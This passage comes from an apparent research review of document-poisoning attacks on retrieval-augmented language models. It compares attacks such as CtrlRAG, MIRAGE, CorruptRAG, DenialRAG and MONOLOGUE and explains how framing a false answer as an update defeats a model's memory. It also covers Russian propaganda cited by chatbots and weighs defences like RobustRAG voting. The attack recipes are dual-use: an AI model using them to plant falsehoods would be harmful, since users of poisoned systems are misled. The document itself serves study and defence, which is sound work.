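On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, PoisonedRAG's texts filled all five places in the context and crowded out the true passages, yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 82.9%, most likely because the model had learned the answers in training. The new attack filled only 3.9 places on average but cut accuracy to 42.5%. Its documents contain arguments against the right answer as well as for the wrong one, which may explain the difference, though the two kinds of text differ in other ways too.

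In *CtrlRAG*, Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who uses the passages a system displays to refine a planted document. He plants a first draft, asks the target question and checks where the draft ranks among the displayed passages. He then plants copies that are each missing one word. If a copy ranks at least as high as the draft, the missing word wasn't helping, and he can replace it. A small language model suggests replacements that fit the sentence, and he keeps the highest-ranked version that still makes the false claim.

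With five documents per question, CtrlRAG succeeded on 88% to 92% of MS-MARCO questions across five commercial models. When the attacker could see which passages the system used but not their order, it succeeded on 62% to 80%. The method also requires a system that indexes new text quickly, because the attacker has to plant a shortened copy for every word he tests. The attack would be very slow against a search engine that takes days to pick up a page.

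Sui and colleagues found that the black-box version of PoisonedRAG did worse on newer models than in the original study. It succeeded on 60% to 80% of MS-MARCO questions. With Claude 3.5, it succeeded on 40% of Natural Questions items and 36% of HotpotQA questions. CtrlRAG succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions items with Claude 3.5. Sui and colleagues found that this model could give the right answer even when every passage in its context was false.

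They suggest that models check general knowledge against memory but tend to accept figures from the passages, because they learned the figures less well. The attack worked best on MS-MARCO, which has many numerical questions. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that models more readily give up answers they are unsure of. However, the comparison is between whole question sets, which differ in more than their share of numbers.

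### Questions and documents outside the benchmarks

All these attacks assume the attacker knows the question in advance. A real attacker may know the subject he wants to lie about but not what people will ask. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker doesn't know the question and can plant only one document.

The attacker begins with a genuine document that contains the fact he wants to change. A language model plays six kinds of reader, such as a novice, a critic and an expert, and writes the questions each might ask about that fact. It then rewrites the document around the false claim and works some of the questions into the prose, where they don't stand out the way PoisonedRAG's copied question does. The attacker scores each draft on how close it is to the guessed questions and whether a stand-in model follows it over the genuine document. A language model explains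 why the best draft beats the worst and edits it accordingly, for up to 20 rounds.

The tests used biomedical papers (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and texts about recent events (TiEBe), which are longer and more specialised than the documents in the usual benchmarks. Each dataset had 1,000 trials, all with questions that the attack had not seen. The older attacks received the same guessed questions as MIRAGE, so they did not have the exact wording of the real question, which several of them depend on.

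MIRAGE's published success rates cover only the trials in which the retriever found the poisoned document. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all trials that succeeded:

| Corpus | Attack | Retrieved (%) | Believed once retrieved (%) | Succeeded overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | PoisonedRAG | 69.6 | 56.3 | 39.2 |
| BioASQ | RAG Paradox | 38.8 | 64.9 | 25.2 |
| BioASQ | MIRAGE | 75.7 | 78.3 | 59.3 |
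| FinQA | PoisonedRAG | 93.1 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| FinQA | RAG Paradox | 98.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 |
| FinQA | MIRAGE | 99.7 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| TiEBe | PoisonedRAG | 99.9 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| TiEBe | RAG Paradox | 93.3 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| TiEBe | MIRAGE | 100.0 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

Retrieval is an obstacle in the biomedical corpus, where even MIRAGE's document stayed out of the top five in about a quarter of trials. The retriever rarely found the texts of some other attacks. It found those of DIGA, another black-box attack, in 0.8% of trials on BioASQ and 6.2% on TiEBe. In the financial and news corpora, it nearly always found PoisonedRAG's text, and most of that attack's failures on TiEBe occurred because the generator did not give the false answer even after the text was retrieved.

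Retrieving more passages barely changed MIRAGE's success rate on BioASQ, which was 59% with five passages, 58% with ten and 60% with 20. The retriever found the planted document more often when it returned more passages, reaching 95.1% of trials with 20, but the additional legitimate passages made the generator less likely to give the document's false answer.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker tried to falsify a whole document instead of a single fact. Chen, He and colleagues measured retrieval rates of 40% to 90% in this setting, but MIRAGE changed the answer in only 16% to 19% of all trials. One document has to match questions on many subjects, and each false claim gets little support. An attacker who wants to corrupt everything a system says about a subject would need many documents or a better method.

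The attacker also needs a genuine document, or something close to one, to start from. Published medical papers are easy to get, but a company's private files are not.

### Poisoned text cut into chunks

The documents in the usual benchmarks are so short that splitting them into passages, or chunks, makes no difference. In a longer document, a chunk boundary can split the poisoned text, leaving the words that match the question in one chunk and the false answer in the next.

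In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested existing attacks on a system with 128-token chunks and found them much less effective than the original studies reported. AuthChain succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books, with the open model Llama3-8b as generator. Its planted texts averaged about 115 words, often too long for a single chunk. The different questions, the smaller model and the retrieval of three passages instead of five may also have affected the result.

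Confundo trains a small language model to write poisoned texts that still work after being cut into pieces. During training, the program cuts each text at a random point, scores both pieces and rewards the model based on the higher score. The model therefore learns to put enough in each piece for either to work alone. Other rewards favour fluent text and text that still works when the question is reworded. The program scores similarity with three encoders to avoid depending on one retriever.

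The resulting texts averaged 31 words and succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions. Rewording the questions reduced the success rate by 7%, compared with 40% to 50% for the older attacks. Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller drop than that for PoisonedRAG, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, but they planted five texts per question and used short documents.

Confundo's attacker still has to know which question to target, though not how people will phrase it. MIRAGE's attacker doesn't need to know the question, but plants and controls a whole document. Neither paper measures how well an attack works when the attacker doesn't know the question and can only insert a short passage into someone else's document.

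### Russian propaganda in commercial chatbots

The best-known recent evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner Group, founded in 2021. The EU and the US have sanctioned it. Demos, a British think tank, studied how chatbots treat the group's articles. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported on the study for Euronews in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

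For the report *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products. They wrote prompts about these narratives in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. According to Miller in *AI Manipulation*, the report covers 3,000 responses.

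All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, cited one of its articles as evidence for the story about human meat. In 16.6% of responses, a model endorsed the foundation's claims or presented them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

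The study shows that false articles from a known influence operation reach commercial systems and sometimes change what they tell users. It does not show that anybody wrote those articles to poison a retrieval system. The falsehoods were deliberate, but the foundation could have been writing for human readers and ordinary search engines. One of the researchers told Nilsson-Julien that the Russians had surrounded the documents with hundreds of small technical details to make them visible, which the researcher called information warfare. That would be evidence of an effort to get the articles found, but weaker evidence that chatbots were the target, because the same details could also raise a page's position in a normal search.

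The researchers are partly concerned about future misuse of "generative engine optimisation", which adapts web pages so that chatbots will retrieve and cite them. Miller counts more than 50 companies that already sell this service, which helps pages meet PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition. He told Euronews that the study does not accuse the companies of working for states, only of building skills that a hostile government could use.

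The 16.6% figure is also not an attack success rate. It includes replies that merely treat a claim as debatable, and the study based its prompts on the foundation's own narratives, which made the foundation's articles more likely to come up than in everyday use. OpenAI replied that its model had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said that the study had tested a raw model rather than its finished assistant.

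Intent is just as uncertain in earlier studies of Russian material. Maristany de las Casas (2025) found in *Talking points* that almost a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about the invasion of Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Citing such a source may be appropriate, for example when a user asks for Moscow's position.

*Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Russian material in bulk. The article named the practice "LLM grooming" and described a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. Its theory concerns training data as well as live search, and a false claim that enters the training data becomes part of the model's memory.

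UTS (2025) reports on an audit that found little support for the grooming theory. Researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. A competing explanation is that chatbots cite sites carrying these narratives when reliable outlets have published little on the topic, which Maristany de las Casas calls a data void. A lurid story that only one outlet has published is an extreme case, because there are no true passages for the attacker to crowd out.

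## 2025–2026: planted documents that present a false answer as an update

A model that learned a fact well may reject a planted document that merely asserts a false answer, because the document contradicts the model's memory. An attacker can lower that risk by writing that the remembered answer used to be right but has since changed. Such a document, called a false update here, conflicts with the model's memory only over whether the answer still holds. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 use this idea or something close to it, and each needs only one planted document per question.

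### Why memory cannot check an update

Take the tribunal whose appeal period was 30 days when the model's training data ended. If a retrieved notice gives the period as 45 days and claims that it was never anything else, the model's memory is evidence against the notice, because the training data would probably have contained the figure 45. If the notice gives 45 days as a new rule, adopted after the training cutoff, the memory is no help. The model would remember 30 days whether or not the tribunal had changed anything. With C for "the rule changed after the cutoff" and m for "the model remembers 30 days":

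$$P(m \mid C) = P(m \mid \text{not } C)$$

The model can then judge the notice only by how often such rules change and how often notices of change are true.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the notices. Suppose a system covers 1,000 facts of this kind, and 10% of them have changed since the cutoff. The corpus contains an update notice for 80% of the changed facts and, by mistake, for 1% of the unchanged ones. That makes 80 true notices and 9 false ones. If N means that a notice exists, then:

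$$P(C \mid N)=\frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1+0.01\times 0.9}\approx 0.90$$

If a model believes every notice, it is right about nine times in ten. If attackers then plant false notices for 80% of the 900 unchanged facts, there are 720 false notices and 80 true ones. A fact with a notice is then only 10% likely to have changed, which is what the model would have assumed without any notice.

Attackers can do a lot of harm well before that point. With 80 false notices in total, covering fewer than 9% of the unchanged facts, a notice is as likely to be false as true. An attacker who cares about one question needs to add only one false notice, which lowers the share of notices that are true from 89.9% to 88.9%. An operator who checked a sample of notices would have no reason to distrust them, and the client would still miss her deadline.

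Memory still helps when the notice dates the change to before the training cutoff, since the training data should then include the change. It also helps with facts that can't change, such as who hosted the first football World Cup. At most, the record could be corrected. If that had happened for only one such fact in 1,000, the same notice would make a correction about 7% likely. Many questions in the published tests concern such facts, and the models often accepted the update anyway.

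### Four ways to treat the true answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one text per question. The attacker starts the text with a copy of the target question to attract the retriever, as in PoisonedRAG, then writes that the true answer is outdated and that newer data gives the false answer. The attacker gives no reason for the change but claims that many other documents in the corpus are out of date. In CorruptRAG-AK, the version that later studies test, a language model rewrites this fixed pattern as ordinary prose. The attacker then checks that a model reading the result gives the false answer.

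According to Zhurekbay and colleagues, attackers had mostly avoided addressing the true answer directly because they worried it might trigger what the model had learned. Their attack, DenialRAG, names the true answer and rejects it. The planted passage opens with the false answer, includes the question's key terms, explains why older sources supposedly got the answer wrong, and closes by citing a record or an institution. In one example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, and the attacker wants the system to answer 24. The attacker's passage claims that the lower number comes from older summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode.

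*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent an event that supposedly made the true answer outdated, such as a discovery or a change of policy, and a list of institutions that accept the false answer. In one example, the true answer is Greg Wise, who played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*, and the false answer is Hugh Grant, who was in the same film. The attacker invents newly catalogued studio contracts to justify the change.

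*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the fourth attack, MONOLOGUE. The attacker first asks the system the target question and five follow-ups to learn which sources it relies on, which records it hasn't seen, and what it would answer if those records changed. The attacker then writes a passage that presents the true answer as the earlier record and describes a later correction in the same kind of source. The test also included the *Chicago Fire* question, for which the planted passage gave 23 as the original count and cited later studio records for 24.

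| Attack | Treatment of the true answer | Support for the false answer | Length in words | Queries to the target system before planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AK | Outdated | Unspecified newer data | About 30, plus the question | None |
| DenialRAG | A mistake in older sources | A reason for the mistake and a cited record | Up to 100, plus the question | None |
| ToxicRAG | Accepted until an invented event | The event and, by default, 15 authorities | Up to 220 | None |
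| MONOLOGUE | Correct as the earlier record | A later correction in a trusted kind of source | 40 on average | 6 |

Updates and contradictions can be hard to tell apart. A DenialRAG passage treats the true answer as a mistake, which is closer to a contradiction, but it may also cite updated records. Zhurekbay and colleagues classify CorruptRAG as an update, while Zhao and colleagues group it with attacks that rely on blunt contradiction. Both descriptions are fair, because CorruptRAG's planted text calls the true answer both outdated and incorrect.

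### One planted document among honest ones

PoisonedRAG worked best when its planted texts filled most of the context. Zhang and colleagues limited it to one planted text per question and tested it on four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. It succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, compared with 85% to 97% for CorruptRAG-AK.

The argument about memory suggests a reason for the difference. An honest passage that states the true answer is evidence against a planted document that makes a plain false claim, but only weak evidence against one that claims the answer has changed, because a page written before the change would contain the old answer anyway. More such pages don't help unless some were written after the supposed change.

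Two results fit this account. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when Zhang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30. When they tested a defence that added five texts stating the correct answer to each question, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 74% to 81% of questions, while PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 1% and 17%.

Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small open models the DenialRAG passage alone and then with up to 19 genuine passages. Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer 86% of the time with the planted passage alone and 83% with all 19 genuine ones. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 87% to 93%. Changing the planted passage's position among five passages made almost no difference.

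Genuine evidence may also have been scarce in some of these tests. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge which of the top five passages were relevant for 50 Natural Questions items, and for most questions it found fewer than three. Retrieving more passages may therefore have added irrelevant text instead of text that contradicted the attacker. The test with five added correct texts avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that a false update can outweigh a majority.

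### Eight models without defences

Zhurekbay and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing five attacks on eight models with 100 questions from each of three datasets. Each attacker planted one document, the retriever returned five passages, and the system had no defence. The table gives the average success rate over the three datasets, in percent.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Prompt injection | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
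|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67 | 85 | 49 | 77 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 79 | 87 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 73 | 87 | 80 | 85 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 60 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 52 | 45 | 46 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54 | 63 | 94 | 84 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 38 | 55 | 79 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43 | 44 | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Against GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 76% of questions from Natural Questions, 91% from HotpotQA and 69% from MS-MARCO. DenialRAG succeeded on 44%, 44% and 31%, respectively, no better on average than PoisonedRAG, which simply asserts the false answer.

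Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check DenialRAG's claim against its memory because the passage explicitly states that the remembered answer is wrong. With an update, the model has to work out whether the document is newer than its knowledge, which it can't do from memory alone. This repeats the cutoff argument and may well be part of the explanation.

The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, however, because a CorruptRAG text is also shorter and describes other documents as out of date, which could lead the model to discount the genuine passages beside it. Zhang and colleagues deleted the words "outdated" and "latest" one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, and the success rate of CorruptRAG-AK fell by at most three points. But each deletion left the other word in place, so the text still read as an update. A direct test would compare two versions of the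 same passage that differ only in whether they claim the true answer was never right or is no longer right.

Newer models were not reliably safer. Zhurekbay and colleagues report that all five attacks were less effective on average against the larger or more recent models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). DenialRAG's average success rate fell by about 30 points and CorruptRAG-AK's by only about 12. They therefore call CorruptRAG-AK more stable, but its success rate varied widely within this group, from about half of the questions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-flash to around 80% with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

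Prompt injection was the most successful attack on GPT-5.2, at 92%, 99% and 91%, but fell to between 53% and 57% on GPT-5.5. Better training against injected instructions could explain that drop. But such training would do little against a false claim about the world, and it wouldn't explain why DenialRAG, which contains no instructions, fell from 69% to 40% between the same two models.

### Does it help to mention the true answer?

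Zhurekbay and colleagues removed or changed parts of the DenialRAG passage and tested the altered versions on four models. Leaving out the denial caused the largest drop, 17.1 points on average. A one-sentence denial without the explanation scored only about 5 points below the full passage. Keeping the style of a correction without naming the true answer led to a drop of about 9 points.

Moving the denial to the end of the passage lowered the attack's success rate by 12 points. Zhurekbay and colleagues conclude that the attack works better when the passage settles the conflict early. The drop might instead come from the changed ending, since the passage normally ends by repeating the false answer and the altered version ends by discussing the true one. The four models tested did not include GPT-5.5, which resisted DenialRAG best, so the experiment can't show whether the denial helps or hurts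 the attack on that model.

For MONOLOGUE, Zhao and colleagues compared three treatments of the true answer, each with and without an account of how the correction came about. They used 100 Natural Questions items and Llama-3.1-8B. The success rates, in percent, were:

| True answer | With an account of the correction | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | 82 | 65 |
| Refuted | 73 | 64 |
| Not mentioned | 60 | 55 |

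In both experiments, the attack worked better when the planted document addressed the true answer than when it avoided it. There is weaker evidence that conceding the true answer works better than refuting it. The conceding version succeeded on 15 questions where the refuting version failed, and failed on 6 where the refuting version succeeded. If the two were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). Without an account of the correction, the two versions performed about equally well. Conceding the true answer may help only if the attacker also explains what replaced it, but a test of 100 questions on one small model isn't enough to establish that.

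The benefit of questioning the system first is also uncertain. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this step, the success rate fell from 82% to 73% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 77% on HotpotQA, and rose from 40% to 41% on MS-MARCO. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the questioning adds nothing, an attacker could use MONOLOGUE without contacting the system.

### Where MONOLOGUE loses

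On Llama-3.1-8B, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of the questions in Natural Questions, 82% in HotpotQA and 40% in MS-MARCO, compared with 65%, 49% and 60% for CorruptRAG-AK. On MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG-AK had the higher success rate with all three retrievers that Zhao and colleagues tried.

They suspect that CorruptRAG's more direct wording gives it an advantage on the keyword-heavy questions in MS-MARCO. Their retriever returned MONOLOGUE's document for 99% of these questions, usually in first place, so retrieval can't be the problem. The generator had the document but gave its answer less than half the time. Questions that the system already got wrong don't explain the difference either, because MONOLOGUE's rates were 79%, 78% and 38% on the questions it answered correctly before the attack.

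Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4-14B, three other open models. MONOLOGUE, CorruptRAG-AK and AuthChain each had the highest success rate in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. MONOLOGUE had the highest average, at 60%, against 56% and 53% for the other two. An attacker couldn't tell from this modest lead which method would work best on a particular system.

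The planted documents had little effect on other answers. Zhao and colleagues added 100 of them to the Natural Questions corpus at once and asked 100 unrelated questions. The retriever returned none of the planted documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 62% to 61%. An operator who monitors general accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

### The same attacks in three studies

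Three of the studies tested the older attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with the same three datasets and one planted document per question, so their results can be compared directly. Each cell gives the success rates, in percent, on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

| Attack | Zhurekbay and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 56, 55, 47 | 34, 33, 14 | 30, 22, 34 |
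| AuthChain | 83, 78, 75 | 58, 63, 33 | 80, 70, 55 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 66, 74, 75 | 65, 49, 60 | 77, 61, 62 |

AuthChain's success rate on MS-MARCO ranges from 33% to 75% across studies. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AK has a higher rate than AuthChain in one study and a lower one in the other two. The studies differ in how they chose questions, which retriever they used and how they scored replies, and each team built its own copies of the attacks. For CorruptRAG-AK against GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues measured 85% to 89%, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 36% to 57%.

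No study compares all four attacks under the same conditions, so a ten-point difference between attacks from separate papers means very little. Zhao and colleagues did not run DenialRAG or ToxicRAG, and Lu and colleagues did not run DenialRAG or MONOLOGUE.

Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91% for ToxicRAG on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. ToxicRAG beat the other attacks in eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset and tied in one, by margins of up to 11 points. These results need particular care because the search covered only a small sample of each corpus. For Natural Questions, the system searched 100 planted documents and 115 to 127 genuine passages, instead of the full 2.7 million. Planted documents made up almost half of the collection and nearly half of the passages that the generator received, including some that the attacker had written for other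 questions.

The results also varied between runs. ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items with Llama-3-8B in the main experiment, but on 71% in a separate test of retrievers that appears to have used the same settings. That 17-point difference is larger than any of ToxicRAG's margins over the other attacks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each test once and that the attacks may not have received identical questions, and they claim no statistical significance.

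### What counts as a success

Zhurekbay and colleagues measure attack success by string matching, which Dahal and Xiong found can greatly overstate it. String matching is especially risky for false updates, because a careful reply will often mention both the old and new values, as in "23, although one source claims 24".

The rates for CorruptRAG-AK on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could therefore be inflated. But the same rule applied to DenialRAG, and on GPT-5.5 the gap between the two attacks averaged 39 points (32 on Natural Questions, 47 on HotpotQA and 38 on MS-MARCO). The rule alone could explain this gap only if GPT-5.5 mentioned rejected updates much more often than rejected corrections, which can't be checked without reading the replies.

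String matching can also undercount successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with human checking on GPT-4o-mini's replies to MS-MARCO questions. CorruptRAG-AK's success rate was 93% by string matching and 96% by human checking, while PoisonedRAG's was 58% and 73%. The model had probably often paraphrased the attacker's answer. They therefore used a language model as a judge, which came closer to the human figures. But they told it to decide only whether the reply contained the attacker's answer, so their check reveals little about replies that mention the answer in order to reject it.

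Zhao et al. and Lu et al. use a stricter test, which requires the reply to adopt the false answer and counts a refusal as a failure. The judge for MONOLOGUE is instructed to ignore an answer that appears only in a negation, in a hypothetical, or inside a longer number, such as "36" in "1936". A manual review of 150 of its verdicts found 98% correct. For ToxicRAG, three researchers labelled 300 replies, and the judge agreed with the majority on 285.

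The MONOLOGUE judge's instructions include the successful *Chicago Fire* reply as a worked example, which might make the judge more likely to accept other replies phrased as corrections. Even so, the high rates under these stricter rules are good evidence that false updates change the answers of small open models. The only result for GPT-5.5 is the string count.

### Settled facts and untested models

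Most of the questions are trivia. Zhang and colleagues' examples include which part of a cell is the centre of heredity and which county a Californian town is in. An update to the first answer makes little sense, so a model that accepts one has evidently not checked whether the fact can change. But the test provides little evidence about how models handle facts that do change after a training cutoff.

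A few questions suit the purpose better. Lu and colleagues' examples include the price of a blood test and the current representative of a congressional district. None of the four papers reports separate results for such questions or varies whether the supposed change falls before or after the cutoff. False updates might succeed more often on facts that can change, because the claim is more plausible, or less often if the retriever finds genuine documents recent enough to contradict them.

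Some successful attacks contained errors that a careful reader would catch. MONOLOGUE's passage about *Chicago Fire* dated the original episode count to January 2013, more than two years before the season began, but Llama-3.1-8B still gave the planted answer, 24. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a model answered that a sprained wrist lets a person fly. They selected that example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such absurd claims succeed. It also seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that models resist implausible values.

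The instructions may explain part of this. Lu and colleagues told the model to answer from the supplied documents, and Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same wording. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models told to use only the document followed a false sentence almost every time, which suggests that such an instruction can lead a model to disregard both what it learned in training and whether the text is plausible. The same false updates might succeed less often if the operator asked the model to question what it reads.

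The newest models with published results in the four papers are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Zhao and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4.1-flash in their set-up but report no results for it. None of the four papers tests GPT-6 Astra or any Claude or Gemini model, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Results for the GPT models tested may not carry over to these. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus gave a document's wrong answer about half as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 also differed sharply in which attack worked best against them.

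## 2024–2026: defences and what each one gives up

Most of the attack rates so far come from systems with no defence. A false update can read exactly like a true one, so the system needs other evidence to tell them apart. Published defences draw on the model's memory, agreement among the retrieved passages, a more sceptical reading, or a record of where each document came from. All of them can also discard true information, and researchers have measured that loss much less often than attack success.

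### Checking documents against memory

TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages and removes those that appear inconsistent with what the model learned in training or with the other passages. AstuteRAG instead has the model compare the passages with what it learned and merge the two into one answer.

If a model learned in training that the tribunal's appeal period is 30 days, a real notice of 45 days contradicts what it learned as much as a fake one does. A system that rejects whatever contradicts its training therefore also rejects true updates. What the model learned may also be corrupted, since attackers can poison training data too. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) leaves this threat out of its study of defences.

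Sui and colleagues measured the loss most clearly, by testing six defences against their own attack, CtrlRAG. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 90% of questions. The table gives the attack success rate and the system's accuracy with each defence, in percent.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate texts | 90 | 100 |
| Removing texts with statistically unusual wording | 68 | 100 |
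| Rephrasing the question | 54 | 100 |
| Retrieving more passages | 40 | 97.5 |
| Removing passages that conflict with memory | 14 | 76.7 |
| Retrieving more passages only when memory and documents disagree | 12 | 95.5 |

Checking passages against the model's memory stopped most attacks, but the system also lost nearly a quarter of its correct answers. Sui and colleagues attribute the loss to time-sensitive and specialised questions, where the model's memory is unreliable. They report a single accuracy figure for all questions, so the 23-point drop does not measure how often the filter rejects true updates.

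Whether such a filter is worth having depends on how often anyone attacks. Suppose a wrong answer is equally bad whatever caused it, and the undefended system would otherwise score 100%, as it did with three of the other defences. If L is the accuracy that a defence costs and B is the amount by which it lowers attack success, the defence prevents more wrong answers than it causes only when the share of questions under attack exceeds

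$$a^{*}=\frac{L}{L+B}$$

For the memory filter, L is 0.233 and B is 0.76, so attackers would have to target more than 23% of all questions. Few operators face attacks on that scale. But the calculation treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, and an attacker will choose questions where a wrong answer does unusual harm.

The last defence in the table is Sui and colleagues' own, and its threshold is only about 5%. The system answers each question twice, once from memory alone and once with documents. If the answers match, it gives that answer; otherwise it retrieves more passages and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. If the answers still differ, it gives the one from the documents, so that it can accept a true update.

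Sui and colleagues say that this blocks 78% of attacks. The figure appears to be the drop of 78 points from 90% to 12%, which would be 87% of the attacks that had worked before. (Their text gives the remaining success rate as 14% in one place, and their table gives 12%.)

The defence dilutes planted passages with genuine ones, which suits it to attacks that state a plain falsehood. It would probably do less against a false update, since CorruptRAG worked about as well with 30 retrieved passages as with 5. If extra passages don't change the answer, the two answers will keep disagreeing until the rounds run out, and the system will then give the attacker's answer.

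### Letting the passages vote

RobustRAG, a 2024 system by Xiang and colleagues, relies on agreement among passages. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, using only that text. The system then combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that enough of them share.

A false update is much less effective when the model reads each passage separately. A planted text may claim that every other document is out of date, but the model doesn't see that claim while it reads the others, so even a persuasive text can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

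This makes a guarantee possible, provided that the attacker controls no more than a fixed number of the retrieved passages. The principle is easiest to see in a plain vote. Let t be the number of honest passages that yield the right answer, w the largest number of honest passages that agree on the same wrong answer, and c the most passages the attacker can control. The right answer wins, whatever the attacker writes, if

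$$t > w + c$$

Suppose the retriever returns five passages about the tribunal. Four genuine pages give the correct period of 30 days and one planted notice gives 45. The model reads each passage alone and answers 30 four times and 45 once. The genuine pages give no votes to any other answer and the notice can add only one, so no rewording of the notice could change the result. With two planted notices among the five, 30 days would still win by three votes to two, but with three it would lose.

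Now suppose only one of the five passages states the correct period. Another is the planted notice, and the remaining three describe the tribunal without mentioning deadlines, so the model answers "I don't know" for each. The vote is tied at one each, and the guarantee no longer holds. If one of those three pages mentioned a 45-day period at another tribunal, the false answer could win by two to one.

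The vote also fails when the notice is genuine. If the tribunal has moved to 45 days and four older pages still list 30, then 30 days wins by four votes to one, and the system rejects a true update without consulting the model's memory. An operator could give newer pages more votes, but anyone who plants a document can put a recent date on it.

Reading passages separately also lowers accuracy on questions that require facts from several documents, because no single passage contains the answer. Bin Munir and colleagues measured this on HotpotQA, with 50 retrieved passages and five planted ones. RobustRAG held attack success to 1%, but only 5% of its answers were correct, compared with 74% for an undefended system with no attack.

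That 5% is probably too low. In a smaller run with 30 questions, the same setting gave 53.3% accuracy, and a different threshold for keeping keywords gave 66.7% with an attack success rate of 3.3%. Bin Munir and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two runs and do not base any claim on the low figure. They also used a simplified method of extracting keywords. There is less doubt about how much computation RobustRAG needs. It called the model 31 to 36 times per question in their tests.

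### Asking the model to be sceptical

InstructRAG, as Zhurekbay and colleagues used it, adds instructions to evaluate the retrieved passages critically. These instructions are easy to add, and Jeripity Venkata's experiment gives some reason to expect them to work, since GPT-5.5 and Claude mostly ignored a false sentence when the instruction warned of possible errors. But the warning also applies to true passages, so a model that relies less on all retrieved passages will accept fewer real updates unless it can tell which passages are unreliable.

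Rephrasing the question before the search takes even fewer resources and gives up very little. It is meant to block planted texts that contain a copy of the expected question. But the rephrased question has the same subject, so the retriever usually finds the planted text anyway.

### Five defences against five attacks

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested these defences against five attacks on six models, each time with one planted document among five retrieved passages. The table shows their published success rates, in percent, averaged over the six models and three datasets.

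| Attack | No defence | Rephrased question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53 | 49 | 30 | 50 | 19 | 31 |
| AuthChain | 67 | 64 | 40 | 44 | 19 | 40 |
| Prompt injection | 74 | 73 | 30 | 64 | 19 | 26 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 74 | 71 | 42 | 61 | 20 | 39 |
| DenialRAG | 76 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 18 | 47 |

RobustRAG leaves the least attack success in every row. The averages conceal large differences between models, however, which are easiest to see for a single attack. For DenialRAG, averaged over the three datasets:

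| Model | No defence | Rephrased question | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 81 | 87 | 56 | 24 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 78 | 79 | 51 | 26 | 48 |
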